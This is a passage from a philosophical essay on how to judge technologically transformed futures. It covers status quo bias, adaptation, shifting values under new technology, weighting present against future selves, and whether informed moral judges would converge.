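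Even if habit fully explained the refusal, plugging in might still be a mistake. A villager may stay in her valley only out of habit, and it may also be the best place for her. De Brigard concluded in 2010 that the usual reaction is not evidence that people value contact with reality, which is a weaker claim than that reality has no value. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation, but neither explanation can establish the claim in the title.

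Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, note that Nozick considers one individual's choice, whereas people who build a technological world shape the lives of later generations. Like De Brigard's students, those generations would be judging a world from the position of already being inside it. If they said they would never go back to our world, we should be as suspicious of their answer as of our own reluctance to enter theirs.

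### Testing a preference for the way things are

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, count as irrational. They describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with a reliable supply chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. The customers with the unreliable supply chose to keep theirs almost as often.

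The status quo bias also appears in newer experiments. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) gave two American samples of 311 and 316 people four decision problems from a classic 1988 study. Describing an option as the current arrangement made it more popular in the problems about a budget, an investment and a choice of college jobs, but not clearly in the one about the colour of a car.

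Bostrom and Ord devised their test to find out whether this bias lies behind an objection to some change. Suppose a critic of the transformed world thinks that people would be worse off if they had to work less. The test then goes as follows:

1. Take the quantity that would change, here the hours of necessary work in a week, and suppose that it now stands at 40.
2. Ask the critic whether a small cut, to 39, would make life worse overall.
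3. If she says yes, ask whether a small increase, to 41, would make life better.
4. If she thinks that this would be worse too, ask her why 40 happens to be the best number.

Few points on a curve are peaks, so the current value of 40 is unlikely to be one by chance. A critic who cannot explain why 40 would be the peak has reason to suspect that she favours it because she is used to it.

The test is much weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose life gets worse at the same steady rate as the working week moves away from some ideal length in either direction. Someone who prefers 40 hours to both 39 and 41 must place the ideal between 39.5 and 40.5. Someone who prefers 40 hours to both 0 and 80 can place it anywhere between 20 and 60. The second preference doesn't require the coincidence of 40 hours being almost ideal, and the change to the transformed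 world is closer in size to this second case. A critic can pass the test by saying that somewhat shorter hours would be good but having no necessary work would be bad.

She might also have good reasons for favouring the present arrangement. Bostrom and Ord consider four:

- **Evolution** may have fitted people to it. That might explain the size of the human heart, but the 40-hour week is far too recent.
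- **The transition** may cost too much. Closing the workplaces where people meet their friends would be a real loss, though the cost comes once and the free time continues.
- **The risk** may be too great. Uncertainty includes unexpected gains as well as losses, so it favours caution only when the expected losses are larger.
- **The change may not benefit anyone who exists now**, because it would turn them into different people or replace them. This is more plausible for a drastic alteration of the mind than for a shorter week.

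Xiao and colleagues list further explanations that would make the preference rational. A current arrangement has usually survived some scrutiny, and people who lack the time to study every alternative can sensibly keep one that works. These reasons support keeping a tried institution more than they support refusing to try another. Cohen's attachment to existing valuable things is a different kind of reason because it does not depend on costs or ignorance. Bostrom and Ord accept that becoming fond of a mug is not irrational, but they think someone making an ethical judgement has to do more than report what she is fond of.

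They have a second test that takes account of transition costs and risks. In their example, a poison in the water threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that cancels the effect. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this, so it seems that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the poison.

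The same test is less conclusive about work. Suppose a blight raises the valley's working week from 40 hours to 50, and new machines bring it back to 40. When the blight ends, the week will fall to 30. Nobody would spread the blight again, but a villager who values being needed might want to switch some of the machines off. That is not absurd in the way poisoning the water is, and if she would really do it, she has met the challenge.

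Passing the test does not make a person right. Bostrom and Ord discuss Michael Sandel, a philosopher who objects to parents choosing their children's genes. He may pass because he apparently thinks parents already have too much influence over their children and wants them to have less. A villager who wants a 30-hour week and a neighbour who wants a 50-hour one can also both be free of status quo bias. The test can expose a verdict that its holder cannot defend, but it does not show which of these two has the better standard.

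### Getting used to new machines

People may also misjudge an unfamiliar world because they imagine arriving in it suddenly. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, writing on OUPblog, says that we picture how happy we would be to wake up on a starship and conclude that people in the twenty-third century will be just as happy. But those people will have grown up with starships and will find them normal. Agar calls this process hedonic normalization, and he thinks that ignoring it leads us to overrate how much technology raises the happiness of later generations.

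Agar makes the same point about the past. A modern visitor to ancient Pompeii would find the filth in the streets unbearable, but it did not affect the inhabitants in the same way. A reader asked why people who were used to dirty streets would have wanted cleaner ones. Agar answered that people can be used to something without thinking it perfect, and that technology does improve life, but by less than we tend to suppose.

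Agar's account is plausible for starships but much less plausible for medicine. A family in 1750 might have expected to lose a child and still grieved no less when the child died, and the child had no chance to adapt. His argument also counts against some fears about the transformed world. If people adapt to comforts, they may also adapt to having no job. A worker who judges a future without jobs by imagining losing her own tomorrow may therefore overestimate how useless her great-grandchildren will feel.

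A hedonist can accept these corrections and lower her estimates of future happiness. Someone who thinks that freedom or knowledge matters apart from how it feels will ask what people are adapting to. Villagers may adapt so well that they no longer mind taking orders from a landowner's machines, but on this view their contentment does not make their situation any less bad.

### Other people's morals

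People who judge a distant future also have to guess what its inhabitants will believe. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton (2017) found in six studies that people expect others to come to share their opinions. Both supporters and opponents of Donald Trump, for example, expected people in the future to share their view of him. Participants made similar predictions about scientific beliefs and about tastes in entertainment and consumer products. The effect was larger than people's well-known tendency to overestimate how many others already agree with them, and it was strongest for views they regarded as objective.

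When two opposed groups each expect future generations to agree with them, at least one group must be wrong. So a planner's confidence that future generations will approve of her choices is poor evidence that they will. The experiments don't show which group holds the better opinion. They also don't support the idea that treating a view as objective makes it biased, since people may expect a true view to spread.

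Many people combine this hope with the belief that morals are getting worse. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results. Yet people's answers about the behaviour of those around them, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before, hardly changed over the decades. If people had been growing steadily worse for seventy years, those answers should have worsened too.

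Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more about bad behaviour than good, while their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, so the present always looks worse than the past. As this explanation predicts, participants did not see the same decline among people they knew well or in the years before they were born.

Standards may have fallen along with behaviour, so that people no longer notice rudeness, but this is less likely to affect answers about definite events, such as whether someone had mugged the respondent. The surveys mostly concern everyday kindness and honesty, so they would not settle whether a society had become worse by abandoning a religious duty or by tolerating factory farms. Whether either counts as decline depends on the standard used to judge it.

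### What people picture when they picture extinction

A judgement about the future can also change because people start to consider something they had left out. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They adapted Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone thinks the last is the worst. They asked whether the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent is worse than the step from 80 per cent to extinction. Anyone who gives great weight to all the lives that could follow if humanity survived should say the second step is worse.

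In one of the studies, only about 23 per cent of people said so. The share rose to about 50 per cent when participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and to about 77 per cent when they read that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future, better than the present in every conceivable way.

This differs from a pure framing effect, in which people change their verdict although what they are judging stays the same. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, 72 per cent chose a health programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain over a gamble, but only 22 per cent chose the same programme when told that 400 would die. At least one of those patterns must be a mistake. The people who read about a wonderful future had a different future to judge, so changing their answer was reasonable. Most of the people who read the plain version were probably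 thinking about the deaths and not much about what would come afterwards.

The 77 per cent may have disagreed about what would be lost. One participant could read "better in every conceivable way" and imagine endless pleasure, another great discoveries, and a third a restored wilderness. All three could call extinction the greater loss, but they would disagree if asked to choose between these futures.

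## Whose values count when technology changes values

Participants in that study ranked the wonderful future by the values they already had. The technology that made such a future possible would probably have changed their descendants' values. Someone choosing between technological paths therefore has to decide whether to rank them by today's values, by the values people would hold in each future, or by a mixture of the two.

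### How search engines changed what people wanted

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed two short notices about an auction of property to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Hardly anyone would have seen them again in print, but the newspaper put its archive online, and more than a decade later a Google search for his name still brought them up. He complained to the Spanish data protection agency, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2014 the court recognized what became known as the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask a search engine to stop listing results under their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. The public's interest in the information can outweigh the request.

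Enthusiasts for the internet once valued its ability to keep a record of everything. That view nearly reversed after a teacher lost a job over an old photograph with alcohol in it, and people who had long since served a prison sentence found that employers saw the conviction first.

The American philosopher John Dewey described how values change in such cases. A new situation makes people uneasy before they can say what is wrong. Their unease conflicts with general values they formed in earlier situations, so they investigate and try a remedy. If similar remedies work often enough, people's general values change, and they apply the changed values to new cases.

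How much values changed in this case is debatable. Britain has let people withhold some old criminal convictions since 1974, so the idea that a person's past should eventually be forgotten is older than Google. Before search engines, forgetting mostly happened on its own, and few people had to ask for it. Someone in 1980 who foresaw search engines might well have wanted the same protection. If so, the court's ruling was an improvement by the values of both 1980 and 2014. The harder cases are those in which earlier people would have rejected the later values even if they had understood the circumstances.

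### Studying values that nobody holds yet

Writers about the far future often assume that technology will change enormously while values stay roughly as they are. In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), Danaher considers this a failure of imagination and proposes that researchers systematically study how values could change. He describes a value system by what it counts as good, whose good it counts, how it ranks these things, and whether people should promote or protect them. The villagers could therefore change their values by starting to care about privacy, by counting the wolves' suffering, or by ranking leisure above light instead of below it.

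Danaher suggests three kinds of method. Researchers can map the possible versions of a value. For example, Christian List and Laura Valentini distinguished four conceptions of political freedom, based on whether only actual interference or also possible interference limits freedom, and whether all interference does or only the unjust kind. Researchers can also use history, psychological experiments, and comparisons between societies, such as Japan and countries that use fewer robots, to look for what causes values to change. Finally, because a lone author tends to follow one technology and one favourite value, Danaher recommends groups whose members produce ideas, criticise one another's, and then settle on a joint result.

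Danaher's own first attempt at such a map links a society's values to the kind of intelligence it relies on. A society that relied on capable individuals would prize self-reliance and responsibility, while one that relied on coordinated groups would prize cohesion and the common good. If machines did all the important thinking, Danaher expects people to prize pleasure, games, idleness and abundance. He calls the map too simple and says it is informed speculation. Still, if it is even roughly right, people in a society that relied on machines might give little weight to the complaint that nobody needs them.

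Danaher wants to prepare people for a range of possibilities rather than forecast which one will happen. He also separates how values will change from how they should. *Understanding value change* (2022) similarly treats accounts of how values should change as relatively independent of accounts of how they do change. A planner who knew exactly what people would value in 2300 would still have to decide how much those values should influence her choice.

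### Energy and values

Morris, whose index of social development measured energy capture, later argued that energy also explains what people value. *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) begins with his first excavation in Greece, in 1982. An old man known as Mr George rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a bulging sack. One of the students asked why she wasn't riding, and Mr George answered that she didn't have a donkey.

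Morris thinks Mr George held the values of a farming society and the students held those of a society that burns fossil fuels. He distinguishes three broad systems of values and compares their attitudes to hierarchy and violence.

| Main source of energy | Hierarchy | Violence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | People mostly prefer equality | Quite tolerant |
| Farming | People prefer hierarchy | Less tolerant |
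| Fossil fuels | People mostly prefer equality | Very intolerant |

Foragers cannot count on finding food, so they share it when they have it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, most foraging groups thought that a man who acted superior should be humbled. Farming without machines takes a lot of manual labour, often forced, and families hand down land, so farmers came to see rank, slavery and the obedience of wives as natural. Fossil fuels then made large, mobile, specialised populations possible. These populations do better with political equality and equality between the sexes, though they still tolerate large differences in wealth.

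According to Pitetti's (2017) review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris argues that a farming village could reject hierarchy, but villages that accept it are more likely to survive, so in the long run nearly all farming societies accept it. In Morris's words, "each age gets the thought it needs".

Richard Seaford, a classicist, objected that classical Athens was a farming society but does not fit the pattern. Morris replied that his three systems are deliberate simplifications, and that every scholar has to simplify. Pitetti finds this too easy, and criticises an example from Morris's own life. On a research trip to Kenya, Morris and his companion had planned to do without servants but ended up hiring local women to cook and fetch water. Morris took this as a sign of how a farming society changes people's values. Pitetti answers that Kenya already belongs to the fossil-fuel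 economy, and that people in England also depend on poorly paid workers, who are just farther away. These criticisms count against the claim that energy dictates values in detail. It is more plausible that a society's way of getting energy makes some values much easier to sustain than others, and this looser claim is enough to suggest that machines that did nearly all the work would change values too.

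Morris concludes that philosophers who look for one perfect system of values for everybody are probably wasting their time. He also thinks our own most cherished values will probably stop being helpful fairly soon, and that people will then abandon them.

In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a reply printed in the same book, Korsgaard (2015) distinguishes what people value from what is valuable. Morris's evidence is about what people have valued, while the philosophers he dismisses ask what is worth valuing. Even if slavery helped farming states outlast their rivals, that would not show that the slaves should have lived as they did. An age may "need" a thought only in the sense that thinking it helps some groups survive.

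The distinction also matters to the people who hold the values. If someone convinced Mr George that his view of donkeys had helped villages like his to survive, he would still have to decide whether to get off and let his wife ride. Similarly, a forecast that our descendants will stop caring about equality does not give us a reason to stop caring about it now. Anti-realists can also draw a version of the distinction, between what people value and what they would value after reflection.

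Morris's theory can still pose a problem for a realist. If fossil fuels would have made people believe in equality whether or not equality matters, our belief in it is poor evidence that it matters. Street argued the same about values that evolution favoured. Korsgaard's distinction shows that an age can be wrong about what is valuable, but not which age is wrong.

### Choosing for a self that does not exist yet

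Individuals also make choices that change their values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul examined experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Having a first child often does both. Before the birth, a woman cannot know what it will be like for her to be a mother, and afterwards she may no longer have the preferences she based her decision on.

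Paul also imagined an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say it is marvellous and they would never go back. But they say this as vampires, and you can't tell whether their enthusiasm is a reason for you, as a human, to join them. Paul concluded that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would like best. She suggested that they could instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life and new preferences would be like.

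Curiosity is a reasonable basis for choosing to become a parent or a vampire, since the person who chooses will at least live with the result. It is a worse basis for transforming a civilisation, because most of the people who would live in the transformed world have no say in whether to build it.

The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a different answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person can treat her selves at different times somewhat like members of a committee. In the simplest case, she scores each option by her present values and by the values she would have later if she chose it, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. Pettigrew also includes past selves. A planner can apply the same method to a whole society.

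Suppose the villagers can either carry on as they are, which would leave their values unchanged, or transform the valley with machines, which would give their descendants new values. Let *w*, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight on present values, and 1 − *w* the weight on later values.

| | By present values | By the values people would hold later | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the present course | 10 | 10 | 10 |
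| Transform | 2 | 12 | 12 − 10*w* |

The last entry comes from 2*w* + 12(1 − *w*), which equals 12 − 10*w*. This is higher than 10, the score for keeping the present course, only if *w* is below 0.2. A planner who weighted present and later values equally would give transforming a score of 7 and keep the present course.

### What could fix the weight

Pettigrew thinks people can rationally choose from a wide range of weights. That may be acceptable when someone is deciding about her own life, but the villagers need a reason to prefer one weight to another, because the answer depends entirely on *w*.

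The villagers might give every generation an equal say. If one present generation and *n* later ones each count once, *w* is 1/(*n* + 1), and transforming wins once there are five later generations. Enough later generations would outvote almost any objection, even though the rule looks fair. If transforming scored −100 by present values, 56 later generations would still be enough for it to win. The villagers would also have to accept the chemist's drug that makes everyone enjoy dogfights, because on the scores given earlier the drug wins whenever *w* is below one third.

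They could instead give later people less weight the more their values differ from present ones. This rules out the drug, but it would also have given the descendants of the villagers of 1750 less weight because they hated cruelty. A third proposal is to give later values more weight if people reached them by learning something. That fits both cases better, though someone still has to decide which changes count as learning.

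There is also a problem with counting the 12 at all. If the villagers keep their present course, nobody will ever hold the values that produce the 12, so nobody will be disappointed. Parfit described a drug that does no harm but gives whoever takes it a very strong desire each morning for another dose, which is always available. Satisfying that desire every day does not seem to make a life better. But a child who learns to love music also acquires desires she would never have missed, and most people think she gains by it. A realist can say that music is worth loving and the drug is not. An anti-realist can say that she values a life with music and does not value a life on the drug, but then she is using her present values to decide which later values count.

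The choice of *w* faces the same difficulty, because people can only use their present values to choose it. A realist avoids this by not averaging the generations' scores. If there is a true ordering of worlds, the villagers should try to follow it. Each generation's scores then matter only as evidence of that ordering, apart from any value in people getting what they want.

### Whether the two scales match

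Agreeing on a weight would not help if a point meant something different on the later scale than on the present one. If a judge doubles all her scores, her ranking and the relative size of the steps between options stay the same, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But doubling only one of two judges' scores can change their average a great deal.

Let *k* be the number of present points that one point on the new scale is worth. The example set *k* to 1 without justification. In general, the average for transforming is 2*w* + 12*k*(1 − *w*). If *k* is one half, this average never rises above 6, so transforming loses at every weight. If *k* is 2, the average is 24 − 22*w*, and transforming wins whenever *w* is below about 0.64.

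Economists face the same problem when they compare one person's satisfaction with another's. One solution is to set each judge's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 100, but this treats someone who hardly cares about anything as if she cared as much as someone passionate. Another is to find something that matters equally to both judges, such as avoiding an hour of severe pain, and give it the same value on both scales. Parents do something like this when they decide that one child's broken leg matters more than another's broken toy. It works because the children are so alike. The villagers know much less about descendants whose minds machines might have altered, and assuming that pain matters equally to both groups is partly a value judgement.

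### Later judges and better-informed judges

The villagers might have good reason to give later values more weight if later people knew better. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about philanthropy and the long-term future, wants to make decisions that will look good after a great deal of moral progress. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, he says he does not think morality is objective but still cares what he would think of his choices after more reflection and learning. He compares this with taste in art, which he considers subjective but still worth cultivating.

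Some readers objected that such hindsight is circular, a worry also behind Posner's remarks about slavery. Karnofsky replied that by moral progress he means only changes that the reader would count as improvements, whether because people have come closer to the truth or because they know more and reason better. He expects most readers to see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as an improvement, and admits that he has little to say to those who see it as random change.

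This answers the charge that he simply defers to the future, but people must still work out which future judges are wiser. Later generations may have read more propaganda or lost good records of the past. Ideas may also spread because they sound good or bring status. In a poor farming village, people who held a foolish belief about crops would go hungry, and their neighbours would notice. If machines guaranteed the harvest whatever people believed, they could hold foolish beliefs for centuries without visible harm. So the process that corrected some past mistakes might stop working in the transformed world, even if it had worked well until then.

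Inhabitants of that world would know what it is like to live without necessary work, which we can only imagine. But they might not know what it is like to have a village depend on them. John Stuart Mill held, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. Only the generation that lived through the change would pass his test, and those people would have grown up with the old values, so some of their regret might be habit. Their reports would still be better evidence than ours or their great-grandchildren's of what each way of life is like, but they would not settle how much being needed is worth.

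### Designing the people who will judge

So far the new values have been a side effect of the machines, but planners might choose them deliberately. C. S. Lewis, the British writer and literary scholar, considered this possibility in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) and argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. The owners of aeroplanes can refuse to carry passengers and can bomb people who have no aeroplanes. Contraception and selective breeding give living people power over later generations, because the living can use them to decide who will exist and what those people will be like.

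Each generation limits its predecessors' power over it by rebelling against what it inherits. But Lewis imagined an age in which eugenics, psychology and education had become so effective that one generation could make its descendants whatever it liked. Humanity's power to remake itself would then be "the power of some men to make other men what they please". Later generations would have less power than earlier ones, even with wonderful machines, because the planners would have decided in advance how people would use them.

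Lewis also thought that such planners would have only their own impulses to guide them. He believed that all the great moral traditions share a core of objective values, which he called the Tao, and that planners who regarded values as something to manufacture would have abandoned it. This part of his argument depends on realism. An anti-realist will answer that planners can care about their descendants, and that this care can be more than an impulse even if no objective truth requires it.

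The part about power does not depend on realism, and it means that the weighted average has the same weakness as judging by prevailing values, which the chemist's drug exposed. Planners could give the transformed valley a later score of 12, or of 1,200, by designing people who adore it. Counting those scores would count the planners' own preferences again as if they were their descendants'.

An obvious reply to Lewis is that every generation shapes the next. Parents teach children to share long before the children can agree to it. Technology also changes values without anybody intending it, as search engines did, so refusing to plan does not leave later people free to choose their values. If some influence is unavoidable, it may be better for people to think about it than to leave it to whoever sells the technology.

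Lewis anticipated part of this reply. He compared the old kind of teaching to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper dealing with young birds for purposes of which they know nothing. The old teachers passed on standards that they believed bound themselves as well. His comparison makes traditional education look gentler than it often was, since plenty of children learned obedience because it suited their masters. But giving people values still differs from making them unable to question those values. If the valley's children learned how their ancestors had lived, heard the best arguments against the machines and could still switch them off, the planners could learn something from their decision to keep the machines. If the planners had made the children unable to want anything else, that decision would show only that the design had worked.

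## Whether informed judges would come to agree

A free decision by the valley's children to keep the machines would be stronger evidence if informed people with very different upbringings thought hard about the question and independently reached the same conclusion. Realists and anti-realists both have reason to care whether such people would agree.

For a realist, agreement is evidence that people are detecting a truth. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, many philosophers have defended the claim that realism is false if some moral disagreements are fundamental. A disagreement is fundamental if it would persist even if everyone involved were rational, willing to respond to new evidence, and fully informed about the non-moral facts. A realist can reject this claim and hold that some well-informed people miss the truth, but she then has to explain how anyone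 can tell who is missing it.

For an anti-realist, agreement among informed judges can guide choices much as facts about value would have. If every informed judge ranked the wild valley above the cleared one, people choosing between them would hardly need to know whether the ranking was also true independently of the judges. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a forum post, notes that a realist and an anti-realist can both expect all humans to converge after reflection, and disagree only about whether they would have converged on the truth. They can also both expect no convergence, while the realist still holds that one set of values is true. Whether people would agree is therefore largely an empirical question, which researchers can study without first settling the dispute about realism.

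### The spread of liberal values

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that agreement is already emerging. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, rejects Huemer's argument but sets it out clearly:

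1. People in different cultures have been converging on liberal values across many separate issues.
2. If moral realism is true, we should expect values to converge.
3. If moral realism is false, we should expect values to diverge.
4. Either people became more liberal on each issue for purely cultural reasons, or they did so because liberalism is true.
5. Given what each view leads us to expect, the truth of liberalism is the better explanation.
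6. So liberalism is objectively correct.

Huemer supports the claim about convergence with a long list of changes. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 in recent times. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half were when Huemer wrote. Every country has outlawed slavery, which Aristotle and the Bible both accepted. In 1804 the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable for respected politicians today.

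He expects moral truth to produce agreement because scientific truth has done so. In an ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois believed that a muskrat had built the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now give the same account of how the Earth formed.

Huemer argues that values changed too fast for genes to be the explanation. Racial segregation became unacceptable in the United States within a few decades, and no gene for racism vanished from the population in that time. He admits that culture explains why each of us opposes slavery, but this does not explain why so many cultures moved in the same direction. Industrialisation may have made slavery unprofitable, but votes for women, the abolition of torture and the declining glamour of war would still need separate explanations. Huemer thinks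 it would be a remarkable coincidence if these causes all happened to favour one coherent outlook.

He holds that a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than the rest and judge slightly better. John Locke argued in 1689 that governments should tolerate other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's kind of toleration, later reformers could go further. Reformers also tend to argue better than their opponents and hold more influential positions, so their views spread.

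Huemer claims that the injustice of slavery made abolition predictable, not that it physically caused anything. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, then people would probably come to see it as seriously unjust. People tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, so they would probably abolish slavery. This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, which Huemer defends by comparing ethics with mathematics, where people also learn facts that cause nothing to happen. But reformers have nothing to show a slaveholder that is comparable to the proofs mathematicians can check.

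### Other explanations of the trend

Cofnas disputes the claim that values should diverge if realism is false. Like Morris, he notes that foragers resist domination. He reports that no known group of nomadic foragers lets one grown man give another direct orders. Farming then produced large, unequal societies, which destroyed or absorbed their more equal neighbours. But most people in an oppressive society dislike being pushed around, so they demand better treatment when they get the chance. On this account, the spread of liberal values is partly a return to an older pattern, and self-interest is enough to start it. As societies become more peaceful, people also grow more sensitive to violence and find it easier to sympathise with others. Cofnas thinks evolution explains this capacity for sympathy without reference to moral truth.

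This answers much of Huemer's worry about coincidence, because success in one struggle can inspire another. The American colonists declared all men equal while leaving out their slaves, and the excluded groups later used the same language. Cofnas asks why the colonists stopped at themselves if they had recognised a truth about everybody. Huemer could reply that, like Locke, they saw only part of it. But self-interest also explains why concern for foreigners lags behind. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57 per cent said the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 per cent said too little, although aid made up less than 1 per cent of the federal budget. Cofnas claims only that convergence on liberal values gives realism no special support, and his history is plausible enough to establish this.

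In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to *No Easy Eutopia* from the same research organisation, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three more explanations.

- **Historical accident.** If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian.
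- **Economic advantage.** As Morris also thinks, modern economies may do better with liberal values. This advantage could disappear in the transformed world, where human labour would have no economic value.
- **Pressure to conform.** Countries that trade with one another, or want to avoid war, have reason to adopt similar values. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the federal government, announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

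Growing wealth might also have changed values directly. Huemer doubts that people have genes that make them liberal when rich and secure, partly because rich and secure aristocrats were usually the oppressors. But wealth can affect whole societies differently from the individuals within them. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of medicine, on which richer societies spend a larger share of their income while richer people within a society spend a smaller share. A country could likewise become more liberal as it grew richer even if its richest citizens were never its most liberal.

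These explanations can all be partly true, and none of them requires people to have reached their views by reasoning. Hassan therefore seems correct that a realist who appeals to past agreement must also show that people came to agree for the right reasons.

This history also produced the standards by which we call it progress, so our approval is weak evidence of progress, as it was for the villagers whose views drifted at random. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Douglas Hofstadter's description of friends watching a sunset from different spots on a beach, where each sees the line of glints on the water pointing straight at her. People with modern values will similarly see moral history pointing at them. A monarchist who hated liberalism could still count the same elections and abolitions and call them decline, so this effect does not cast doubt on the trend itself.

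Huemer's partial answer is that liberal beliefs do not look like the products of bias, because genes and group loyalty would lead people to favour their own kind, which is contrary to liberalism. But equality also serves the interests of the many people who would otherwise be at the bottom, which makes his argument less persuasive.

Our standards also affect which changes we notice. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism, while Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the huge growth in imprisonment and the rise of factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. Someone who wants as much total happiness as possible might add smaller families to the list. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would have over a billion people.

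### What the surveys found

The World Values Survey has questioned random samples of adults in many countries since 1981. Researchers often plot the answers on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. *Cultural values and digital gap* explains that traditional values centre on religion, family and homeland. As countries industrialise and then move towards a knowledge economy, their people generally become more secular and put more weight on self-expression. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which draws on 81 to 93 societies surveyed between 1981 and 2008, reports a rise in "emancipative" values, which include acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The rise continued in the next round of surveys, which ended in 2014.

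Average acceptance of a practice can rise while countries' views of it grow further apart. If acceptance of divorce rises from 40 to 80 per cent in one country and from 30 to 40 per cent in another, the average rises from 35 to 60 per cent, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 40.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured whether countries' average answers to 40 of the survey's questions became more or less spread out over time. On 27 of the 40, countries moved further apart. The median correlation between time and spread was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no trend and 1 means a perfectly steady increase. The gap grew most clearly between Western countries and the rest. Support for emancipative values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia.

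The correlation is modest and covers about forty years, and a different choice of questions might have given a different result. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who cite the study, warn that they have not checked it. The study also measures attitudes, whereas much of Huemer's evidence concerns laws and practices over several centuries. Countries can diverge in their attitudes to divorce while slavery remains abolished in all of them. Huemer can add that the West is ahead and other regions will follow, as happened in astronomy, but his argument needs convergence that has already happened, not a prediction of it.

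In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world, who might seem to be better-informed judges than the general public. A majority of those who answered the question on moral realism accepted or leaned towards it, but a substantial minority favoured anti-realism. After centuries of argument, philosophers still disagree about whether there is a moral truth to be found. The majority is some evidence for realism, but philosophers read the same books and train one another, so their opinions are not independent. The result also does not show that they agree about which worlds are better.

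### How much agreement would be enough

Broad agreement might be enough to produce a good future without being enough to produce one of the best. If a future's value is a product of factors, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, such as how people treat animals and what sort of happiness they pursue, it can be far lower than the average score:

| Scores on five factors | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
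| 0.9 on each | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 1 on four, 0.1 on one | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 on each | 0.50 | 0.03 |

If the value of a society is the product of five factors, one that gets halfway on each would have only about 3 per cent of the value available to it. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* argues that for most of these factors, no safe option would satisfy most reasonable moral views. If this is right, two judges who differ on only one factor could each regard the other's ideal future as mostly a waste.

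One reply is that the target is wider than this. Someone might want her family and friends to live well and the rest of the future not to be dreadful, and think that this is about as good as things can get. Many futures would satisfy her, and she would not need others to share her values. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing" and argue that a plausible one is surprisingly hard to state. They also concede that most people today probably have no ranking of futures precise enough to express in numbers. This is a large concession, because the multiplication means nothing without such numbers, and people who lack them may be as easygoing as they seem.

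*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, objects that the factors never fall to zero or below, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Letting the factors go negative would not fix this, because the model multiplies them. A society that scored −0.5 for its treatment of animals and −0.5 for its treatment of artificial minds would get +0.25 for the two together, so two harms would count as a benefit. Harms of this kind have to be subtracted from a future's value instead.

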